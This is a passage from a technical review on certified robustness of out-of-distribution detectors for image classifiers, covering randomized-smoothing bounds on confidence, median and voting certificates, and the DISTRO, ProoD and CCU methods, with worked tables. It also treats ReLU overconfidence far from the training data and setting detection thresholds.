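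Most work on smoothing certifies a classifier's label. In the standard method, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), the classifier labels many noisy copies of the input, and a large majority for one class guarantees that no small perturbation can change the majority label. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, object that counting labels discards the classifier's confidence. If it labels 95% of the copies "dog" with 51% confidence in each, the label is very stable although the classifier is close to guessing. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the label's certified radius had little relation to the confidence. An OOD detector therefore needs a bound on its score.

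### How averaging limits the slope

Take a score $S$ between 0 and 1, such as the probability of "dog". Its smoothed version is

$$\bar S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[S(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. In a direction $u$ of length one, the slope of the smoothed score is

$$u\cdot\nabla \bar S(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[(u\cdot\eta)\,S(x+\eta)\big].$$

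The factor $u\cdot\eta$ is positive for noisy copies that lie ahead of $x$ in direction $u$ and negative for those behind it. The slope can therefore be steep only if the copies ahead score much higher than those behind. If the average score is $p$, the slope is steepest when the fraction $p$ of copies furthest ahead score 1 and the rest score 0.

Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$, and $\varphi(t)$ the height of its bell curve at $t$. The steepest possible slope is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, which is $0.40/\sigma$ at $p=0.5$ and $0.28/\sigma$ at $p=0.2$, and approaches zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1. This limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the network.

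The last step is to measure the score on the scale $\Phi^{-1}(\bar S)$. Converting to this scale multiplies the slope by $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, which cancels the factor above and leaves a maximum slope of $1/\sigma$ everywhere. Over a distance $r$, $\Phi^{-1}(\bar S)$ can therefore rise by at most $r/\sigma$:

$$\bar S(x') \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big) \qquad \text{whenever } \|x'-x\|_2 \le r .$$

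*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves this for $\sigma = 1$ and then rescales. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) states it for any $\sigma$ and adds the matching limit on how far the score can fall. Kumar and colleagues reach the same bound from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which describes the best way to tell two distributions apart. No better bound is possible from $p$ alone, because a score that jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary reaches it exactly.

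Suppose the smoothed confidence of the chimpanzee photograph is 0.2. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.2) = -0.84$. For a radius of $\sigma/2$, adding 0.5 gives $-0.34$, and $\Phi(-0.34) = 0.37$. No perturbation within that radius can raise the smoothed confidence above 0.37. Other starting points and radii give these limits:

| Smoothed confidence | r = σ/2 | r = σ | r = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
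| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With several classes, there are two ways to smooth the confidence. One averages the probability of each class over the noisy copies and takes the largest average. The bound holds for every class and rises with $p$, so it also holds for the largest. The other averages the confidences of the noisy copies. If half the copies of a photograph give "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, and the other half give the reverse, averaging the probabilities gives a confidence of 0.5, while averaging the confidences gives 0.9. Averaging the probabilities therefore lowers the confidence for an image whose label changes with the noise.

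Averaging the confidences gives a tighter bound for the same starting value, because confidence with ten classes can't fall below 0.1. Kumar and colleagues state their bound for scores in any fixed range. For a range from 0.1 to 1, a starting value of 0.2 can rise to at most 0.31 within a distance of $\sigma/2$, compared with 0.37 for a range from 0 to 1.

### Estimating the average

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so a certificate starts from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample average of $m$ scores between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true one. With a failure probability of $\alpha$, the true average is at most

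$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the sample average. The certificate must use this upper limit in place of $p$. For a sample average of 0.2 and $\alpha = 0.001$, the number of copies makes a large difference:

| Noisy copies | Upper limit on the true average | Bound within σ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
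| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies per image. The resulting bound can still be wrong, unlike an interval bound. With a failure probability of 0.001 per image, up to one bound in a thousand will be invalid on average.

The certificate covers only the smoothed detector. The original network may still have a narrow peak of 0.99 confidence right next to the chimpanzee photograph, hidden by the averaging. Anyone who wants the guarantee in deployment has to run the smoothed detector there too, which means estimating the average from many noisy copies of every input. With 1,000 copies, the estimate can exceed the true average by up to 0.06 at the same failure probability, so a proven limit of 0.39 on the true average becomes about 0.45 on the reported score.

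*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Each noisy copy requires a full pass through the network, while an interval bound needs only a few passes in total.

### Using the spread of the scores

An average score of 0.2 can come from copies that all score 0.2, or from a few that score 1 and many that score close to 0. The simple bound assumes the distribution of scores that helps the attacker most. Kumar and colleagues tighten it by using several score levels. For any level $s$, the share of copies that score at least $s$ is an average of zeros and ones, so the same limit applies to it. Adding up the limits for all levels gives a bound on the average score.

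Suppose that 100,000 noisy copies of the chimpanzee photograph all have a confidence of exactly 0.2. The true share of copies with confidence above 0.2 is at most 0.6%, again with a failure probability of 0.001. Within a radius of $\sigma/2$, this share can rise to 2.3%. Even if all copies above 0.2 scored 1, the average confidence would be at most $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.023 \approx 0.22$. The simple bound gives 0.37 for the same data.

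Kumar and colleagues derive upper and lower versions of this bound but test only the lower one, which guarantees that a classifier stays confident. It certified clearly more CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images than the simple bound did. OOD detection needs the upper version, which should improve most on the simple bound when an outlier's scores stay consistently low under noise.

### Scores with no upper limit

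The bound on an average requires a score with a fixed range, which the energy score lacks. Clipping the score to a wide range hardly helps. With a range of 0 to 1,000, an average of 7.1 could rise to about 26 within $\sigma/2$, because the bound must hold even if a few noisy copies score 1,000.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replace the average with the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. Let $h_q(x)$ be the score that a share $q$ of the noisy copies of $x$ fall below, so that $h_{0.5}$ is the median. Their result is

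$$h_{0.5}(x') \;\le\; h_{q}(x), \qquad q = \Phi\Big(\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad \text{whenever } \|x'-x\|_2 \le r .$$

For $r = \sigma/2$, $q$ is 0.69. The median anywhere in the ball is therefore at most the 69th percentile at the original image. The proof reuses the bound for averages. Call the 69th percentile $t$ and give each noisy copy a 1 if its score is at most $t$ and a 0 otherwise. The average of these values at $x$ is 0.69. Moving by $\sigma/2$ can lower it to 0.5 but no further, so at least half the copies still score at most $t$.

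Suppose the energies of noisy copies of a house-number image follow a normal distribution with a median of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The certified limits on the median are then 7.6 at $\sigma/2$, 8.1 at $\sigma$ and 9.1 at $2\sigma$. If the standard deviation of the energies were 2, the limits would be twice as far above 7.1.

The same method works for the Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues doesn't need it, because their detector scales every feature vector to length one, so no distance can exceed 2 and the bound on an average applies.

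In practice, the tester sorts the sampled scores and picks one that almost certainly exceeds the true percentile. For 2,000 copies, a radius of $\sigma/2$ and the 99.999% confidence that Chiang and colleagues require, the tester picks roughly the 1,470th score from the bottom, which is the 74th percentile instead of the 69th.

They developed the method for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image, and tested it on the MS-COCO photograph collection with $\sigma = 0.25$ and an $l_2$ radius of 0.36. Smoothing lowered one detector's average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds objects, from 48.7% to about 32%, and the certified average precision was about 4%. An attack reduced recall, the share of objects found, by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certificate is probably very loose, though the attack used only 20 steps and five noise samples. Evaluation required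 2,000 times as much computation as for the original detector.

ROSS, a detector by Stoica and colleagues, also takes the median score over noisy copies of the input, but it has no certificate. The bound on the median wouldn't be enough to certify it, because ROSS adds a bonus that grows without limit as the spread of the scores approaches zero.

### Certifying the decision

The smoothed detector can also decide by majority vote over the noisy copies. If a share $v < 1/2$ of them pass the threshold, the detector rejects the input and every other input within a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-v)$. With 10% of the copies accepted, that radius is $1.28\,\sigma$. This certificate is equivalent to the median certificate, since most copies fall below the threshold exactly when the median does.

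Voting suits models whose uncertainty measures have no natural range. A Dirichlet-based model gives each class a positive number that works like a count of past examples. With two classes, counts of 1 and 1 imply the same 50% probabilities as counts of 100 and 100, but the larger counts indicate much more evidence. A low total count can therefore mark an input as OOD.

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) attacked such models by changing these totals and two other uncertainty measures. It also reports what it calls the first study of certified robustness for these models, based on the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues. Its claim to the first attacks on uncertainty estimates should be limited to measures of this kind, because a year earlier Sehwag and colleagues had attacked OOD detectors by raising their scores.

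In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) smooth a classifier that abstains when its uncertainty is too high. They certify two radii around an image. Within the first, the classifier keeps its label and stays confident, so a score-lowering attack fails. Within the second, it either keeps its label or abstains, so an attacker can't produce a confident wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the second radius is up to 20.93% larger than the radius for a classifier that can't abstain.

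They also report that including uncertainty helps a smoothed classifier detect OOD data. For the chimpanzee photograph, however, the useful guarantee would be that a classifier that abstains keeps abstaining under small perturbations. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows this because it treats "abstain" like any other outcome. There appear to be no other published smoothing certificates for OOD detection from 2024 to 2026.

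### The bound behind DISTRO

Franco and colleagues use smoothing to certify OOD detectors in the $l_2$ norm, but with a different bound. If the largest smoothed class probability $p$ is above one half, their Theorem 3.1 limits the smoothed confidence to

$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad \text{within the radius } \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof multiplies the radius by a maximum slope of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$. Salman and colleagues prove the same maximum as a first lemma, before their sharper result. This maximum is twice as large as necessary because the proof uses only that the score's absolute value is at most 1, which allows scores between −1 and 1.

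The radius comes from the certificate for a classifier's label, which guarantees that the winning class keeps more than half the probability. This makes sense for a dog photograph. For an OOD image, it means that the theorem covers the largest radius where the detector is most mistaken. The radius shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches one half:

| Smoothed confidence p | Radius for σ = 0.12 | Theorem 3.1 | Sharper bound, same radius |
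|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.063 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | 1.92 | 0.99 |

Once $p$ passes about 0.66, the theorem's limit exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing. At $p = 0.51$, the radius is less than one brightness step in a single colour value. The theorem gives no bound for the chimpanzee photograph, which is clearly rejected at 0.2.

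Franco and colleagues say that the slope limit fails for images with $p \le 1/2$. This is a mistake, because neither their proof of the limit nor that of Salman and colleagues requires a minimum value of $p$; only the choice of radius does. Even the steep slope would limit the chimpanzee photograph to 0.60 within $\sigma/2$, and the sharper bound limits it to 0.37.

Franco and colleagues assign a score of 0, instead of a bound, to every image with $p \le 1/2$. An OOD image with a smoothed confidence of 0.45 then ranks below any ID image with a positive score, although the sharper bound allows its smoothed confidence to reach 0.65 under a perturbation of $l_2$ norm at most $\sigma/2$. They also use the upper bound as the score for ID images, which makes a confident ID image look even more confident. The $l_2$ "guaranteed AUC" in their paper is therefore not a proven lower bound on the worst-case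 AUC.

The sharper bound would give a valid one. At a fixed radius $r$, an ID image with smoothed score $s$ provably scores higher than every attacked OOD image whose smoothed score was below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s) - r/\sigma)$ before the attack. For $s = 0.95$, this cutoff is 0.87 at $r = \sigma/2$, 0.74 at $\sigma$ and 0.36 at $2\sigma$. A detector that gives most OOD images a low smoothed confidence could therefore have a high guaranteed AUC, at least for small radii.

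### The three parts of DISTRO

DISTRO puts a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier. It first adds Gaussian noise to the input, which masks some of the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step. Franco and colleagues avoid further steps because these would remove more of the original information and leave the model to fill in the missing detail.

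| Part | Effect | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoiser | Weakens perturbations and makes noisy copies easier to classify | None by itself |
| Classifier with outlier exposure | Gives unaltered OOD images low confidence | None by itself |
| Discriminator from ProoD | Caps the combined confidence | Proven limit for OOD images in the $l_\infty$ norm |

Smoothing is a separate step that can give any of the compared detectors $l_2$ certificates. The random noise in the denoiser does not affect the discriminator's guarantee, because the bound already allows the classifier's probability to be 1.

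In the CIFAR-10 tests, smoothing uses $\sigma = 0.12$, 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001. There are 10,000 ID images and 1,000 from each of eight OOD datasets, so one detector needs 180 million passes. The attacks and interval bounds use an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01. The last column gives the $l_2$ figure that Franco and colleagues call a guaranteed AUC.

| Detector | AUC | Guaranteed AUC, l∞ | Adversarial AUC, l∞ | l2 figure |
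|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 0% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 0% | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| ATOM | 98.8% | 0% | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ProoD | 98.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 52.4% |
| DISTRO | 98.7% | 59.5% | 83.2% | 89.0% |

The last column can be misleading. ATOM has the highest figure, 97.2%, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under the same noise is 0%. Franco and colleagues explain that any slight perturbation makes ATOM classify an input as OOD. A detector that mistakes slightly noisy in-distribution images for outliers should be of little use after smoothing.

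DISTRO's reported advantage on CIFAR-10 is about 13 points, averaged over 13 measures. More than half of its gain over ProoD comes from the three measures that use the $l_2$ bound. The $l_\infty$ guarantee hardly changes, as expected, because the discriminator is the same.

The improvement in adversarial AUC is more interesting, but it was measured only with attacks. Franco and colleagues kept the attack settings that Meinke and colleagues had used on detectors without random noise. They note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so an attack that averages its gradient over many random draws might lower the AUC further.

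Retraining the methods on a common architecture with 50,000 outliers shrank DISTRO's lead over ProoD in adversarial AUC from 19 points to 7 on CIFAR-10, and from 19 to under 3 on CIFAR-100. DISTRO's $l_\infty$ guarantees were worse than ProoD's, at 59.9% against 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% against 37.7% on CIFAR-100. The DISTRO paper suggests that fine-tuning the classifier together with the denoiser could remove the smaller loss in guarantees found with the released models.

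The denoiser helps protect the predicted class. Under attacks of radius 2/255, DISTRO classifies 73.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. An outlier exposure classifier with the same denoiser and no discriminator reaches 73.0%, so the discriminator adds almost nothing to this accuracy. At 8/255, DISTRO's accuracy falls to 27.1%.

Smoothing certifies the correct label for 82.8% of images at $\sigma = 0.12$ and 65.6% at $\sigma = 0.25$, compared with 28.1% and 14.2% for the ordinary classifier. These figures count any certified radius above zero. DISTRO's accuracy on unaltered images is 95.5%, probably measured with weaker noise, since a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each image at $\sigma = 0.12$ is much less accurate. The accuracy and the $l_2$ certificates may therefore come from detectors with different settings.

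### Comparing the two norms

On a CIFAR image, a smoothing certificate with $\sigma = 0.12$ and $r = \sigma/2$ covers a change of 0.06 to a single colour value, which is six times ProoD's limit. If every value can change at once, however, it covers an $l_\infty$ radius of only 0.0011. To match ProoD's $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01, smoothing needs an $l_2$ radius of 0.55. Within that radius, a smoothed confidence of 0.2 could rise above 0.99 at $\sigma = 0.12$. The upper bound on the confidence falls to 0.92 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.56 at $\sigma = 0.55$. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.55, more than half the brightness range, would leave little of the picture visible.

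The conversion gets worse as the number of pixels increases. A change of 0.01 to every value of a 224×224 colour photograph has an $l_2$ length of 3.9. Keeping the limit at 0.56 would require $\sigma = 3.9$, almost four times the full brightness range. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies of this limitation, which is specific to the $l_\infty$ norm. ProoD's discriminator does not need this conversion, even on ImageNet photographs.

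## Guaranteeing low confidence far from the training data

Interval bounds and smoothing limit how much a score can rise within a small ball around an image. A separate guarantee covers inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, such as readings from a faulty sensor that are a thousand times too large. The training data provide no evidence about how to classify such inputs. With $K$ classes, a classifier's confidence should therefore approach $1/K$ as the distance grows, but in most networks it approaches 1.

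### Why confidence tends to 1

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks with ReLU units, including convolutional and residual ones, can make high-confidence predictions far from the training data. As long as the same units output zero, the logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The on-off pattern of the units therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

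Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it travels along a ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a region it can't return, because convexity would place the stretch in between inside the region too. The ray must therefore end up in a region that it never leaves. From then on,

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ pulls further and further ahead, and softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that tends to 1.

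Suppose that far along a ray the logit for "dog" is $0.5\alpha - 1$ and the logit for "cat" is $0.3\alpha + 1$, with no other classes:

| α | Dog logit minus cat logit | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | Cat | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2 | Dog | 0.88 |
| 50 | 8 | Dog | 0.9997 |

Confidence dips where the classes tie and then keeps rising. The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, and it also excludes the rare directions in which the two leading slopes are exactly equal.

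Rescaling the logits only moves the overconfidence farther from the training data. In the example, the confidence reaches 99.9% at $\alpha \approx 45$, or at $\alpha \approx 35{,}000$ with ODIN's temperature of 1,000. The energy score also grows without limit whenever the largest slope is positive. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a related result for a large family of uncertainty measures on ReLU classifiers, showing that these classifiers extend their level of confidence into regions without data.

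Some other architectures do become less confident far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$ centred on the training examples $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every bump approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal and the confidence approaches $1/K$.

### Two densities in place of a discriminator

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added bumps of this kind to a ReLU classifier. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), mixes the classifier's probabilities with $1/K$ in the same way as ProoD later did, but it computes the classifier's weight $q(x)$ from two probability densities:

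$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. While training the classifier, they fit $p_{\text{in}}$ to ID images and $p_{\text{out}}$ to images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

The guarantee holds if every OOD bump is wider than every ID bump. Far from the data, $p_{\text{in}}$ then falls faster than $p_{\text{out}}$, so $q$ goes to zero and every class probability goes to $1/K$. Training keeps each OOD width at least twice the largest ID width.

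In one dimension, take a single ID bump of width $\sigma = 1$ and an OOD bump of width $\theta = 2$ with the same centre. With ten classes, the classifier can't push the combined confidence above these limits:

| Distance from the centre | q | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

If the ID bump were the wider one, $q$ would go to 1 instead, and the classifier's overconfidence would return.

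Meinke and Hein also calculate how far away an input must be for its confidence to stay below $(1+\epsilon)/K$. For two bumps with the same centre in $d$ dimensions, the distance is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1/\sigma^2 - 1/\theta^2}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{K-1}{\epsilon\lambda}\Big(\frac{\theta}{\sigma}\Big)^{d}\Big)} .$$

For a limit of 0.11 in the example, this gives 3.7. The formula printed in their theorem omits the factor of 2, although the factor follows from their proof. If a training example lies at the centre, the printed formula gives 2.6, where the confidence could still be 0.22. The omission doesn't affect the asymptotic result.

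This result is of little use for photographs because of the term $(\theta/\sigma)^d$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so with the same widths, $r$ is about 75. A typical ID image in this simplified model is about 55 from the centre. The value of $q$ is still practically 1 at a distance of 74 and practically 0 by 77. A chimpanzee photograph has much the same overall brightness, colours and smoothness as a dog photograph, so it probably falls well inside the boundary, where CCU leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged.

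### Certified balls around noise

CCU also bounds the confidence throughout a ball of radius $R$ around an input. The bound assumes that a perturbation moves the input $R$ closer to every ID centre and $R$ further from every OOD centre, even if no single perturbation could do both. In the one-dimensional example, the bound for an input at distance 5 with $R = 1$ is 0.15, while the true maximum is 0.104.

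Meinke and Hein tested this on 200 images of uniform noise. Around each image, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below $1.1/K$, or 11% for CIFAR-10. They then attacked several detectors inside the same balls, with 500 steps and 50 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0% for ordinary training, outlier exposure, ODIN and Mahalanobis, 99.9% for ACET and 100% for CCU. The 100% isn't guaranteed, but the certificates guarantee an AUC of at least 94.7%. The remaining 5.3% is lost to CIFAR-10 test images on which CCU's confidence is below 11%.

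The comparison favours CCU because it uses exactly the balls that CCU can certify. These balls are also large, though none contained a training or test image. CCU loses little performance on ordinary data. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.2%, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training, and its AUC against CIFAR-100 is 94.2%, compared with 95.3% for outlier exposure.

### Why the guarantee fails near photographs

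The ball around an image in CCU is an ellipsoid. Its distance is $\|C^{-1/2}(x-y)\|_2$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the ID images, so a change counts for more in a direction in which those images vary little. To compare CCU with GOOD, Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated how large the ellipsoid must be to contain a whole $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$:

$$R = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}(C)}},$$

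where $\lambda_{\min}(C)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, the variance in the direction of least variation. (They print the largest eigenvalue of $C$ where the largest eigenvalue of $C^{-1}$ belongs.)

Natural images vary far more in some directions than in others. Meinke and Hein raised very small eigenvalues to one millionth of the largest, but a change can still count a thousand times as much in one direction as in another. For CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01 per value has an $l_2$ length of up to 0.55. In a direction whose eigenvalue is at that lower limit, this counts as much as a change of length 550 in the direction of greatest variation, about ten times the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. The conversion must allow for this worst case, which makes $R$ too large for a useful bound.

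Even for uniform noise, the resulting bounds exceeded the confidence on every ID test image. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two kinds of ball. CCU also has a real weakness near photographs, since an attack of radius 0.01 made it overconfident on the chimpanzee photograph.

### ProoD's negative weights

ProoD gets the same limit without densities, through the sign constraint on the last layer of its discriminator. Let $h(x)$ be the features that enter this layer. They come from ReLU units, so none is negative. The log-odds that the input is ID are

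$$g(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b, \qquad \text{with every weight in } w \text{ negative}.$$

Consider the ray $\beta x$ for growing $\beta$. By the argument of Hein and colleagues, it eventually stays in one region, where $h(\beta x) = \beta\,Ux + c$ for some matrix $U$ and vector $c$. No entry of $Ux$ can be negative, because the corresponding feature would then drop below zero for large $\beta$. If $Ux \neq 0$, at least one entry is positive, and since all the weights are negative, $w \cdot Ux < 0$. Therefore

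$$g(\beta x) = \beta\,(w \cdot Ux) + w \cdot c + b \;\to\; -\infty .$$

The discriminator's output $q$ therefore goes to zero, and the combined confidence goes to $1/K$, even if the classifier's own confidence tends to 1 along the same ray. The bias shift $\Delta$ delays the decline but doesn't change the limit. If the log-odds fall by 0.15 per unit of $\beta$, a shift of 3 delays the decline by 20 units. Unlike CCU's theorem, the result gives no distance at which the confidence becomes low.

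The condition $Ux \neq 0$ excludes rays along which all the features stop changing. On such a ray, $q$ stays constant, possibly at a high value. Since the features can only lower $g$, the discriminator's output is highest where every feature is zero.

Meinke and colleagues searched for such rays. They started from random points on a sphere of radius 100 and took 20,000 gradient steps to raise $g$ while staying on the sphere, then repeated this for another 20,000 steps at radius 1,000. They followed $q$ further outwards along 100 of the resulting directions, and even the highest value across these directions fell to zero. Raising $g$ is a sensible target because it means switching features off, which a violation requires. But testing 100 directions can't rule out exceptions in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

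In a second experiment, they moved away from CIFAR-100 photographs in random directions. Average confidence approached its maximum for every model they tested except ProoD and GOOD. GOOD has no guarantee of low confidence far from the training data, but in the outer regions they examined, all the units in its last hidden layer were off, so its logits stayed constant. Hein and colleagues had considered this exception to their theorem hardly imaginable for a normally trained network. GOOD's constant output there has low confidence, but the same behaviour in ProoD's discriminator would keep $q$ at its maximum.

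### Uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages its predictions over these distributions. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents confidence from becoming arbitrarily high, even if only the last layer is Bayesian.

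With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. Along a ray, the mean and standard deviation of this difference both grow in proportion to the distance, because the same uncertain weights multiply ever larger features. If the mean is always twice the standard deviation, the difference is positive for 97.7% of the possible weights, and the confidence tends to 97.7%, which is below 100% but still far from 50%.

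*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses this remaining gap by adding the equivalent of infinitely many ReLU features. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so the standard deviation outgrows the mean and the confidence tends to 50%. The extension can be applied to a Bayesian network that has already been trained, with little extra computation and no effect on predictions near the data. Neither the original network nor the extended one bounds the confidence in a perturbation ball.

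### When an input can get that far

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ray soon leaves the set of valid images and can't reach the limit within it. They multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor and measured how far the images had moved when the confidence reached 99.9%. They also set all values above 1 back to 1 and counted how many of the resulting valid images had a confidence above 95%. The same paper's ACET defence trains on attacked outliers.

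| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% after clipping, ordinary | Above 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The clipped images show that ordinary networks are badly overconfident on some valid images. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the values are exactly 1, so the images are mostly white with scattered darker values. ACET largely fixes this overconfidence on three of the four datasets, but it doesn't remove the problem at infinity. On MNIST, it only raises the factor at which confidence reaches 99.9% to one that no real input would reach. ProoD has the right limit at infinity, but its guarantee is weak on uniform noise inside the valid range. For an image classifier,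 the guarantee at infinity therefore adds very little to a bound around each image.

The case is stronger for inputs without a natural upper limit, such as a pressure reading, a bank balance or the time since a measurement. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to networks in which only some inputs grow, so a single unbounded input is enough. The other inputs stay fixed and contribute only a constant to the first layer, so the original proof applies to the rest. The paper's model forecasts a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a future date. On synthetic and real data, its predictions had already reached their limit a few years beyond the dates in the training data.

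*Exactness at Inference* (2026) suggests why the limit can be so close. No training examples lie beyond the edge of the data to create more region boundaries there, so the outermost regions tend to begin near that edge. This is a plausibility argument, and boundaries can still lie further out.

A simple range check would catch the faulty sensor's reading before it reached the network. It is less useful for the Alzheimer's forecast, where it is legitimate to ask about a date beyond the training data, and confidence should fall gradually as the date moves further away.

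## Setting the threshold and combining guarantees in use

A deployed detector has to accept or reject each input, and a proven bound guarantees rejection only if it is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.60 and the proven bound is 0.37, no attacker within the radius can get the chimpanzee photograph accepted. If the bound is 0.79, the certificate is still valid, but an attack may succeed.

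### From a bound to a decision

The threshold should be set on ID images held out from training, because networks are usually more confident on their training images. With 1,000 held-out images, a threshold between the 50th and 51st lowest scores accepts 95% of them. The rejection rate on new ID images will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%.

Let $U(z)$ be the proven upper bound on the score in the ball around an OOD image $z$. If $U(z) < \tau$, the detector provably rejects every image in that ball. The certified FPR95 is the share of OOD images with $U(z) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of ID images. As with the AUC, the true worst case lies between this figure and the adversarial FPR95, which is the share of OOD images accepted under the strongest attack found.

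In ProoD, the design with an added discriminator, the confidence with ten classes is at most $0.1 + 0.9\,\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the proven limit on the discriminator's output. For a threshold of 0.60, certified rejection therefore requires

$$\bar q < \frac{0.60 - 0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.556 .$$

This limit applies after the bias shift. With $\Delta = 3$, the discriminator's limit before the shift must be below 0.059, so it must assign every image in the ball a probability above 0.94 of being OOD.

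Randomized smoothing has a similar cutoff. At the same threshold, the smoothed confidence of the original image must be below 0.40 to certify a radius of $\sigma/2$ and below 0.23 to certify a radius of $\sigma$. A radius of $2\sigma$ would require confidence below 0.04, which is impossible with ten classes because confidence never falls below 0.10.

The certificate applies to the original image, but the deployed system receives only the altered one, so an operator can't tell whether a certificate covers a particular input. The certified FPR95 is an estimate, from test images, of how often an attacker could succeed, and it holds only for OOD images like those in the test.

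### Why a fair AUC can hide a useless threshold

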